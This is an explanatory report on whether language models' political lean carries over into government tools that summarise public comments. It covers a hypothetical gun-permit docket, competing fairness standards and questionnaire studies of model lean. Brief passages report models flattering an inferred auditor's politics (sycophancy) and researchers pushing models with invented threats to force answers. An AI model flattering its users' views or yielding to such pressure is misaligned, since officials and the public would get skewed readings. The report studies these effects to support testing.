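# Political lean in language models and whether it reaches summaries of public comments

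## How language models process public comments and where a political lean could enter

Governments often have to consult the public before settling a new rule. US federal agencies do this through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to consider the significant points before it issues the final version. British departments run similar consultations, around 500 a year according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. In either country, a *public comment* is a free-text statement that a member of the public sends to a consultation, a rulemaking or an organised public deliberation, saying what they want, value or object to.

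Reading public comments is slow. Some British transport consultations draw hundreds of thousands of responses, and sorting the free text by hand typically takes more than half of the consultation budget, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). Governments have therefore begun to use language models for part of the reading. When researchers ask these models political questions directly, the answers tend to fall left of centre. It is harder to tell whether the same tendency affects how the models interpret other people's comments.

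### Chat models and where a lean comes from

A chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers build it in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they run it over a vast body of writing (web pages, books, news, forums, code) and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, including a partisan one, in the same manner, but it has no consistent manner of its own.

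A political lean could enter during post-training. People write sample answers for the model to copy. Other people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what these raters preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training, which overlaps with this process, teaches the model to refuse some requests and to hedge on others, often including political questions.

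A model's *political lean* is its tendency to favour one political side when someone asks it for views or arguments of its own. This lean can enter at either stage of training. The pretraining text may contain more writing, or better-argued writing, from one side. Raters may unknowingly give higher scores to answers that resemble their own views. A developer's written rules on hateful speech or disputed science can have a political slant that nobody intended.

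An agency can build a comment tool on such a model without changing the model. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) described how its tool worked in a public record, *Consult*, in May 2025. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the team wrote and tested prompts but did not train the model further. Any political lean GPT-4o had when OpenAI supplied it therefore presumably remained.

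### Governments that already do this

By October 2025, Consult, a tool built by DSIT's Incubator for AI, had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, according to Horton's *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (2025). In September 2026 the unit was still testing it on a small number of live consultations and planned a wider release for 2027. The Department for Transport's tool, CAT, had processed 200,000 responses by the end of 2025. CAT uses Google's Gemini models, and in April 2026 Google cited its use on driving-test booking rules. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses generative AI to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

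### Two hundred comments on a gun permit

In a hypothetical example, a US state proposes to require a permit to buy a gun, and 200 residents send comments, 120 opposing the permit and 80 favouring it. The side a comment takes on the proposal is its *stance*. Stance is generally a poor guide to political party. Most of the 120 opponents would probably be on the right and most of the 80 supporters on the left, but one opponent might be a left-wing lawyer who expects the police to refuse permits to black applicants. Stance on a proposed bypass may reveal almost nothing about a commenter's politics.

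Software first cleans the comments by pulling text out of attachments, removing duplicates and screening out what the rules exclude. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejects comments that contain threats or profanity, and it posts one sample of a mass-mailed letter along with the number of copies received. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies, such as a form letter with two personal sentences added, require judgement. Suppose 45 of the 120 opponents used a gun club's template and edited it a little. If the tool folds them into a single comment and loses the count, 76 opponents remain against 80 supporters, and supporters appear to be the majority. A model with a political lean could be more likely to treat similar comments as copies when they come from one side. It could also read "come and take it", an old gun-rights slogan, as a threat.

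Long letters then need to be divided into passages by topic, which PNNL, a US national laboratory that develops AI for environmental reviews, calls "bracketing". Each passage counts as a separate comment. If the 80 supporters' letters yield three passages each and the 120 opponents' letters yield one each, the supporters produce 240 "comments" and the opponents produce 120. Deciding where to divide a letter also takes judgement, since "slow, expensive and unconstitutional" could be one objection or three.

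Many tools next label each comment's stance. The CDC tried sorting comments by topic and tone before it turned to generative AI for this. HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments* says the reason for the change was that a classifier trained by hand on one rule may fail on the next, where people argue about different things. Generative AI is more flexible, but nobody has defined the line between the labels for that particular rule. For example, a hunter might write that background checks are fine but that a $200 fee and a six-week wait are a joke. This could be read as opposition or as support with conditions. If 15 of the 120 opponents write similar comments and the model labels them all as support, the tally goes from 120–80 to 105–95, even though no single label would look absurd to a reviewer.

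Consult then groups the responses by topic. It sends the model batches of responses that share a stance label, asks for the topics in each batch, and merges the lists into one. The discretion at this step is in deciding which topics to merge. Opponents of the permit may complain about the fee, the burden on poor buyers, and paying for a constitutional right. A model might put all of these under cost but keep the supporters' points about suicide, domestic violence and police safety separate. An official who skims the list would then see three reasons for the permit and one against, even though every comment was assigned to a topic.

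Framing can enter even earlier, from a source other than the model. Consult first expands the consultation question with background, which DSIT typically takes from a summary of the consultation's aims. For the gun permit, this might turn a question about permits into one about permits "to reduce gun deaths". The model would then read the responses alongside the state's argument for the permit.

A *theme label* is the short name for a set of comments that make the same point, and people who never open the comments will read the labels. Consult has a refinement step meant to replace wording that gives away a stance with neutral wording. This works well enough for "descriptive food labelling", one of DSIT's own examples. Neutral wording is harder to find for guns, because each side has its own vocabulary and hears the other's as loaded. Supporters of the permit talk about "gun safety", opponents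 talk about "gun rights", and many supporters now dislike the term "gun control". The refinement step relies on the model to judge which words are neutral, and a political lean may affect that judgement.

Once the list of themes is fixed, the model assigns each comment to the themes it mentions. In Consult, a comment can be assigned to several themes or none. CAT runs the model several times and assigns a theme to a response only if a majority of runs agree. Voting cancels errors that vary from run to run, but not a tendency that the runs share, and in a tool built on one company's models they may well share one. CAT's main human check comes just before this step, when officials read a random sample of responses and correct the theme list. That check should catch a missing theme more reliably than a pattern of doubtful assignments scattered across thousands of responses.

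Models have the most freedom when summarizing, because they write their own sentences. The model selects which arguments to include, how much space each gets, what order they appear in and how strongly each is worded. The content also depends on the kind of summary requested. Erickson (2026), in a presentation on comment-processing tools, distinguishes summaries of a batch (what did the environmental groups say?) from summaries of a topic (what do people say about erosion?) and from notes to prepare for a meeting. A point that leads one of these may be missing from another. One staff member quoted by Erickson avoids the problem by using AI only as an index, to find the letters worth reading. Long before software wrote summaries, a US federal appeals court warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach the duty to consider comments, according to Notice & Comment, the *Yale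 Journal on Regulation*'s blog.

There is direct evidence that a commenter's stated occupation can affect how models summarize the comment. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) took 182 real comments on two federal environmental proposals, changed only the name and occupation of the supposed author, and had eight models write more than 106,000 summaries. Summaries of comments attributed to a "street vendor" kept less of the original meaning and used simpler language than summaries of the same comments attributed to a "financial analyst". Because the comment text was identical, this difference came from how the models handled it. Gender made no difference, and the effects of race were inconsistent. The team did not vary the author's party, and they tested general-purpose models because outsiders cannot access the agencies'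 own tools.

Ranking determines what a busy minister sees. The Incubator for AI describes theme rankings as "the key driver of policy recommendations". Ranking themes by number of comments requires only counting, but the counts depend on how comments were merged and assigned earlier, so a theme that absorbed three complaints will outrank one that stayed narrow. Ranking by quality requires judgement. EPA tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more informative than a thousand form letters, and it may use AI to identify the substantive ones. In the gun docket, a supporter might cite a study of suicide rates while an opponent describes living an hour from the nearest police station. A model's judgement of which comment is better supported will depend on what it treats as evidence, and that could align with a political side.

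The last step is writing the report or the agency's reply. The model may pick the quotations, draft the opening paragraph or propose answers to objections. Its draft influences the final text even when an official rewrites half of it. CAT's designers leave the choice of quotations to people. EPA tells commenters that humans draft its responses, but National Law Review lists a pilot in one EPA region that uses generative AI to summarise comments and draft responses.

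Beth Simone Noveck writes in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, August 2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. In a pipeline, each step also depends on the ones before it. A summary of the "cost" theme can draw only on the comments that an earlier step assigned to that theme, so someone who checks the summary against those comments can find it accurate even if the earlier step missed relevant ones.

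### Lean, slant and transfer

The sections above describe where a political lean could enter, but only testing can show whether it does. Such tests must distinguish lean, slant and transfer. *Lean*, as above, concerns what a model produces when someone asks for its own views. *Slant* is a systematic tilt toward one political side in what a model produces from other people's text. Any model will sometimes get a summary wrong, but slant means that the mistakes keep favouring the same side. *Transfer* occurs when a model's political lean appears as slant in a task such as summarising, labelling or ranking.

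A language model can have a political lean and still summarize comments fairly, just as most parliamentary clerks can write fair minutes despite their own politics. If asked whether states should require gun permits, a model may argue strongly that they should. Given 200 comments on the question, the same model may still report that 120 are against and 80 are for, and explain the opponents' reasons in terms they would accept.

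A summary can also be slanted when the model has no political lean. A model that declines to take sides on guns might still underrepresent opponents of a gun rule, perhaps because they wrote short, angry comments and it keeps more from long, measured ones. The slant could also come from officials' instructions, which even a neutral model might follow. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell a system to ignore any comment that mentions race or gender, according to GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

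Transfer requires both a lean and a slant, but both can be present without it. Suppose a left-leaning model gives the 80 supporters of the permit more than their share of the summary. This could be transfer, but if the supporters also wrote longer comments, a model with no lean, or with a right-wing one, might have produced the same summary. If so, the lean did not cause the slant. Showing transfer therefore requires evidence that the slant depends on the lean.

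An agency could buy a model with no measurable lean and still get a slanted summary of its 200 comments, while a model with a marked lean might summarize them well. Two recent concerns are about the model an agency buys. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to procure AI that is "ideologically neutral", and a technology expert at the advocacy group Public Citizen raised the opposite worry at the panel GovExec covered, that agencies might use Elon Musk's model Grok. The published checks on the British tools do not settle whether a model's lean reaches its summaries. DSIT acknowledges that a proprietary model's biases could distort the analysis of sensitive topics, and relies on careful data preparation and expert review of the output. The Department for Transport tested CAT for bias by comparing its accuracy across demographic groups and found no systematic differences, but that does not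 show how it would treat the two sides of a political dispute.

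## Deciding what a summary without slant would look like

Suppose a model summarises the 200 comments on the gun permit and gives 52% of the space to the 120 opponents and 48% to the 80 supporters. If space should match the number of comments on each side, the opponents should have had 60%, so the summary is slanted toward the supporters by 8 points. If each side should get half, it is slanted toward the opponents by 2 points. An agency therefore has to choose a standard before it can test summaries for slant.

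### How much space each side gets

A summary meets the *proportional standard* if it gives each view the share it had in the input, and the *equal standard* if it gives each side the same space regardless of that share. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) defines both for summaries made up of selected tweets. It endorses neither, because different uses may need different kinds of fairness. Proportional selection gives every tweet the same chance of inclusion, whoever wrote it. The paper's argument for equal selection applies only if the groups' texts are of comparable quality.

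They also described a looser version of the proportional standard, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to check hiring for bias. A group counts as under-represented only if its selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose the gun-permit summary were a list of 25 quotations, 13 from opponents and 12 from supporters, the same 52–48 split. An opponent would have a 10.8% chance of being quoted (13 in 120), and a supporter would have a 15% chance (12 in 80). The opponents' rate is 72% of the supporters' rate, so the summary fails even the looser test.

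| Opponents' share of the summary | Points from proportional (60%) | Points from equal (50%) | Passes the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 55% | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 52% | 8 | 2 | no |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | no |

The same conflict appears in real data. Dash and colleagues ran eight summarising algorithms, all older than today's chat models, on 4,037 tweets about an allergy drug, 62% of them by women. One algorithm picked 27 tweets by women and 23 by men, which was too few women by the proportional standard and too few men by the equal standard. Another picked 31 and 19, which matched the input proportions exactly but was far from an equal split.

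The proportional standard also depends on what an agency counts. If the software counts the gun club's 45 template letters as one comment, the opponents' proportional share drops from 60% to 49%, and the summary that gives them 52% of its space now gives them 3 points too much. "Space" is also ambiguous. A summary might give opponents 52% of the words but only a third of the distinct arguments, or put all of their arguments at the end. Unless an agency defines both how to count comments and how to measure space in the summary, two honest testers can get opposite results from the same text.

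### Measuring the gap when there are more than two groups

With two sides, the gap can be found by subtraction. With three or more groups in order, such as left, centre and right, the measure should also reflect how far the summary has shifted the balance, because moving space from left to right is a bigger distortion than moving it from left to centre. The *Wasserstein distance* does this by multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, then taking the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other.

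For example, an input might be 0.5 left, 0.2 centre and 0.3 right, and its summary 0.4 left, 0.2 centre and 0.4 right. Neighbouring groups are one unit apart. The least movement that turns the input into the summary is a shift of 0.1 from left to right, a distance of two units, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Comparing running totals gives the same answer. The input's totals are 0.5 after left and 0.7 after centre, the summary's are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two differences of 0.1 add up to 0.2. If the summary had moved that 0.1 only as far as the centre, the distance would have been 0.1.

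The number does not show which way a summary has shifted. A summary with 0.6 left, 0.2 centre and 0.2 right is also 0.2 away from the input, but in the opposite direction. A test for slant therefore also needs a signed figure, such as the change in average position. If left is 0, centre 1 and right 2, the average in the first example rises from 0.8 to 1.0, a shift of 0.2 to the right. This scoring also assumes that the centre lies midway between the other groups, which may not be true.

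In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, a study of news summaries, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) used the Wasserstein distance to compare the political mix of a set of articles with that of their summary. They measured the summary's mix by a classifier's confidence that the whole text was left, centre or right. This is a rough measure, because a classifier can be 90% confident that a text leans right when far less than 90% of its content does.

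### Neutral wording and fidelity to tone

A summary can divide its space fairly between sides and still favour one through its wording. One standard is *neutral wording*, which means the summary should neither praise nor criticise. Huang and colleagues measured it as the share of sentences that a sentiment classifier marked as neutral toward the person or thing they were about. Another standard is *fidelity to each comment's tone*, which means the summary should keep the feeling commenters expressed. To measure this, they took the two names that appeared most often in both the articles and the summary, and compared how positive or negative each text was about them.

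A summary often cannot both sound neutral and keep the feeling of the original comment. For example, an opponent might write that the governor is a coward who has never lived more than five minutes from a police station. "Some opponents questioned the governor's knowledge of rural life" is neutral but loses nearly all of the feeling. This is softening, which means restating a view with less force than its author gave it. Checking whether it happens equally to both sides requires a separate test. "One opponent called the governor a coward" keeps the feeling, but a sentiment classifier would probably mark it as negative, even though the summary only reports an insult.

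Neutral wording and fidelity to the comments conflict less if the agency applies them to different sentences. It can require neutral wording in text that isn't attributed to a commenter, such as headings, theme labels and the opening paragraph, and fidelity in text that is. If an automatic score for neutral wording ignores attribution, a model will score higher by removing the anger from the comments.

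### Which standard suits which process

In a federal rulemaking, public comments matter for their arguments rather than as votes. Federal law lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments", and courts expect an agency to answer any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Suppose the permit were a federal rule and one of the 200 commenters noticed that the application form asks for data another statute forbids the agency to collect. A proportional summary would give that comment 0.5% of its space, though it may need a full paragraph.

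The equal standard is not a much better fit, because it divides space by side, while the legal duty concerns issues. If opponents raise nine distinct objections and supporters give three reasons, an even split leaves less space for each objection than for each reason. A rulemaking summary should cover every distinct argument, including those from personal experience, at enough length for someone to answer it. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, the federal comment portal, invites people to explain how a rule would affect them, so the gun owner who lives an hour from the nearest police station has offered relevant support too.

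Comment counts still have some place in a rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States took no position on how much weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments on each side, but it recommended that published totals include identical letters. The GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes from a small body of research that quality matters more than quantity, but adds that mass campaigns may still have political influence. The Center for Progressive Reform objects to dismissing ordinary people's letters as mere votes. It argues that these letters usually give detailed reasons, and that borrowing a group's wording is no worse than paying a professional to draft a comment, as companies do. The easiest way to accommodate these views is to print the tally beside the arguments, for example "120 opposed, 45 of them using a gun club's template."

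A summary of an opinion poll should follow the proportional standard. Pollsters choose respondents so that their answers estimate what the public thinks, and giving both sides equal space would hide the result. The 120–80 split in the gun docket doesn't estimate public opinion, because it counts only the people who wrote in. Even a summary that follows the proportions exactly can therefore support the claim that most commenters oppose the permit, but not that most residents do.

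A citizens' assembly brings together residents, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members need to understand the arguments before they weigh them, so the equal standard is favoured for their briefing papers. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), a paper on news recommendation, ties the right share for each opinion to a theory of democracy. A deliberative theory gives all opinions equal room. Other approaches give common opinions more room, or reverse the proportions so that rare opinions get the most. After the assembly, a report of its members' conclusions should be proportional again.

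Giving every opinion equal space becomes unworkable when there are thirty opinions instead of two. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) chooses a short list using justified representation, a rule from voting theory. If the list has room for *k* opinions from *n* people, it must not ignore any group of at least *n*/*k* people who agree on something. For a list of ten points from the 200 gun comments, the threshold is 20 people, so a group of 15 hunters who accept background checks but object to the fee and the wait would have no guaranteed place. With 14 points, the threshold would drop to just over 14 people, and the hunters would be guaranteed a place. An official who sets the length of a summary for convenience can therefore affect which groups are included.

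### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Some scholars think that the search for a neutral standard is a mistake. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate answer is a political position like any other, that silence helps whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to the term "political bias". They argue that the term is undefined, because bias means a departure from some true value and nobody has properly defined political neutrality. They instead compare models' positions with those of legislators, judges and voters.

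A common reply is to aim for a weaker form of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and thought neutrality of effect impossible. That seems right for summaries, since even an accurate report that 60% of commenters oppose the permit will help the opponents. But an agency can apply the same procedure to both sides. Fisher and colleagues themselves accept the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. One is refusing to answer, which is no use in a summarising tool, and another is presenting every reasonable viewpoint.

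Summaries are also easier to judge than a model's own political answers. *AI's Political Architecture*, from the newsletter freesystems, argues that contested political questions have no ground truth. Whether states should require gun permits is one such question, but how many of the 200 commenters opposed the permit they commented on has a factual answer. Once an agency has chosen a standard, a tester can measure how far a summary departs from it, which largely answers the objection that bias is undefined.

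The choice of standard remains political. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that summarising means selecting and aggregating, and that at the limit it is a decision procedure that turns many inputs into one output. In the gun docket, choosing the equal standard over the proportional one gives the supporters 10 more points. An official who has already seen the tally could choose whichever standard gives the result they prefer. The agency should therefore publish its standard before it opens the docket, when nobody knows which side will be larger. Rawls's "veil of ignorance" rests on the same idea, that people should choose rules without knowing their own position.

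In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping the two levels of approval equal. They had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues. Answers with one paragraph for each side scored 0.68 out of 1 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among people on the liberal side. On average, approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that simply took the rater's own side, though on abortion the loss reached 26% for conservatives. These were answers to political questions, but an agency could also show a draft summary to people from each camp. Such a panel would catch a caricature but would be poor at catching omissions, because its members would not have read the 200 comments.

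Treating both sides alike may also preserve an unequal status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. Their first point answers the objection only if the smaller side is also the weaker one. In the gun docket, supporters of the permit are outnumbered, but the state government proposed it and is presumably on their side.

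### False claims

Suppose that 40 of the 120 opponents write that the permit office will send their names to a federal gun registry, though nothing in the proposal provides for this. A strictly proportional summary would give a fifth of its space to this mistake. Fisher and colleagues warn that setting weak views beside strong ones can mislead readers about how credible each is. Ofcom's *Section five* (2021), the British broadcasting regulator's rules on impartiality, leaves room for judgement by requiring "due weight" for significant views rather than equal time for every view.

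A summary of comments, however, has a different job from a news programme. "Forty commenters believe the permit would feed a federal registry" is true even though the belief is false. Leaving it out would misreport the docket and hide from the agency that a fifth of its commenters have misread the rule. Ofcom forbids broadcasters to misrepresent either views or facts, and a summary can meet both demands in two sentences, one giving the claim and the number of commenters who made it, and the other noting that the proposal creates no registry. Because the count shows how common the belief is, the summary does not need to show this by giving the belief more space.

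False claims can be hard to identify. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret the evidence. Some of the 40 may mean that a future government could misuse the permit records, which is a prediction and a reasonable worry. A model told to remove misinformation might delete that worry along with the error. It might also check the opponents' claims about a registry but let through a supporter's inflated figure for lives saved, which would slant the summary even if every correction was right. Fact-checking should therefore be a separate step from summarising, with the same checks for both sides and a named official who approves each note.

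## Measuring a model's lean with questionnaires and opinion surveys

An agency that has chosen a standard for its summaries can then check whether the model it plans to use has a political lean. The simplest way is to give the model a political questionnaire written for people, make it choose from a fixed list of answers, and score those answers as if a person had given them. Researchers have done this with dozens of models since late 2022. Nearly all the results fall left of centre, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the questionnaire and on how researchers ask the questions.

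### The Political Compass test

The Political Compass is an online quiz of 62 statements about the economy, society, religion, sex and the respondent's country. One statement is "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site weights the answers and adds them into two scores from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean left on the economic scale and libertarian, rather than authoritarian, on the social scale.

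The 24 older models in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) averaged −3.69 on the economic scale and −4.19 on the social one. Newer models still land in the same quarter of the chart. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at −8.38 and −8.10, but these are one model's scores, so comparing them with the earlier averages doesn't show that the lean has doubled. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), Törnberg and Schimmel got left-leaning scores from all six models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

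The quiz is a weak instrument. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that its makers have published little about how they wrote or tested the statements. Some statements have no clear connection to politics ("Astrology accurately explains many things"), and others push the reader toward an answer. The researchers built a replacement from the political questions in the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They score left-wing and right-wing statements separately, taking the share the model agrees with and subtracting the share it disagrees with. They then subtract the left-wing result from the right-wing one and halve the difference, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

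Suppose a model agrees with 70% of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, which gives 0.5. It agrees with 30% of the right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, which gives −0.3. Its total is (−0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.4. A model that agreed with every statement from both sides would score zero, so a habit of agreeing does not count as a political view.

They tested 11 models, all now old, on both sets of statements, using 30 versions of the prompt. GPT-4 scored close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both instruments, but further left on the Compass. The framing of a statement could also reverse the result on a single topic. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, a right-wing answer, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, a left-wing one. The two instruments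 ranked the models in a similar but not identical order. The Compass therefore seems to indicate the direction of a model's lean fairly well but its size poorly.

### Voting-advice questionnaires

Voting-advice questionnaires compare the respondent with real parties, which makes the results easier to interpret. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes one, the Wahl-O-Mat, before each major election. Each party has supplied official answers to all 38 statements in the 2025 version, and the user answers each statement with yes, neutral or no. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) takes its scoring from the Wahl-O-Mat website. An answer that matches the party's earns 1 point, an answer one step away earns half a point and the opposite answer earns nothing. The average over the 38 statements is the respondent's agreement with that party.

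*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given prompts designed to get around its refusals, showed 80.7% agreement with the Left Party, 79.6% with the Greens, 75.3% with the centre-left SPD, 47.5% with the centre-right CDU and 26.9% with the far-right AfD.

Exler and colleagues reduce such a list to one number. They imagine a parliament in which each party's seats depend on the model's agreement with it, and space the parties evenly from −1 to 1 in their actual seating order: Left Party, SPD, Greens, CDU/CSU, AfD. The model's score is the average position of the seats. If seats are proportional to agreement, GPT-4o's figures above give −0.22, or 22% left of centre. Oddly, a model that agreed only with the Greens would count as a perfect centrist, because they sit in the middle of the five.

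From their own tests of a handful of open models, they conclude that bigger models lean further left. The smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and the larger ones averaged 22%. Faulborn and colleagues found little effect of size, and neither group tested enough models to settle the question.

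*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) is the largest recent study of this kind. It compared 66 models' answers to the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire with those of 184 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament. All 66 models fell to the left of the parliament's centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. American, Chinese and European models differed from one another less than the members of most parties do.

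Barmettler then asked eight leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the summary from the government's official booklet. This time most of them agreed more with parties of the centre and centre-right than with the left. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, though only a strong connection would have been detectable with eight models. Grok voted no in 94% of the referendums and Mistral in 83%, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. Barmettler favours the explanation that left-wing parties more often back change, so a model that is wary of concrete changes looks less left-wing when it votes. This fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits GPT-5.4 and Claude less well because they voted yes about half the time. A permit to buy a gun is also a concrete proposal, so a model's answers about gun control in general may be of little use in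 predicting how it would judge this particular permit.

A study of voting advice gives another reason for caution. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had a model recommend German parties to voters. The model recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters to parties by their views, and it hardly ever recommended the Left Party. The Wahl-O-Mat results would have suggested the opposite.

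### Comparing a model's answers with opinion polls

Opinion polls allow a finer comparison than a party's official answers because they record the disagreement among its voters. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They measured the probability a model gave to each option and compared that distribution with the answers of the whole public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

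The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance from the previous section. For one question,

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (number of options − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. The number of options leaves out "refused". Dividing by the number of options minus one puts every question on the same scale, because that is the furthest an answer can move, from the first option to the last. An alignment of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

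Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and people and the model answer in opposite proportions:

| Option | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A fair amount | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Not much | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Not at all | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

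The gaps add up to a distance of 1.0. With four options the divisor is 3, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

The model here reverses public opinion and still scores 0.67, which could be mistaken for fair agreement. A second model that put all its probability on "not at all", the most popular answer, would also be at a distance of 1.0 and score 0.67. A third that gave each option a probability of 0.25 would score 0.83 without expressing any view. The score is therefore lower when a model is too certain as well as when it leans the wrong way. So a tester learns more about lean by comparing a model's scores for different groups than from any single score.

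In the 2023 results, OpenAI's davinci, a model with pretraining only, scored 0.772 for alignment with very conservative Americans and 0.768 with very liberal ones. For text-davinci-003, a version trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.661 and 0.711. The newer model was closer to the liberal group than to the conservative one, but less aligned with both than davinci was. Much of the fall probably came from the newer model typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option. It selected approval of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate not found in any large group of Americans. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

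Newer models still answer more like Democrats than Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 Pew questions to their six models, also using the Wasserstein distance to compare answers. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. Aldahoul and colleagues put 46 policy questions from a large election survey to 41 models and placed them on one scale with the survey's 60,000 voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the most conservative models, was slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

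*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. It measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two distributions option by option and ignores the options' order. "Agree" therefore counts as equally far from "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree", which makes the measure less suitable for political scales.

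The one model tested, built by Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it put a 1.35% probability on the economy, which 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose. When told to answer as a Russian would, it gave answers closer to Russian opinion overall but produced caricatures on some questions. For example, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, a view held by about 31% of Russians. These results are more than three years old and concern nationality rather than left and right.

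### How the method changes the result

All these tests ask the model to choose from a list of answers, but it may not choose one unless the prompt requires it to. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave the Compass to ten models without that requirement. Both versions of GPT-4 gave no usable answers, and even the most compliant model gave none on about a quarter of the statements. Most of the unusable answers explained that an AI has no opinions, and many set out arguments for both sides. The researchers then added pressure, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under pressure, GPT-3.5 mostly chose an answer, but GPT-4 still rarely did.

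They also had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write short opinion pieces on the same statements. On about a third of the statements, the models agreed in multiple choice but disagreed in writing. About two-thirds of the changes on economic statements went from left to right. No response changed from disagreement to agreement, so some of this may reflect a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements rather than different politics. The free-form tests in the next section avoid the fixed list.

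Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Röttger and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), which is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass's own chart for 2020. Across ten wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. More recent results are steadier. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt for 33 models, agreement between the answers averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

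On a different quiz, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that the prompt significantly affected the scores, but the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words did not. A tester with a limited budget should therefore test different wordings before repeating any of them.

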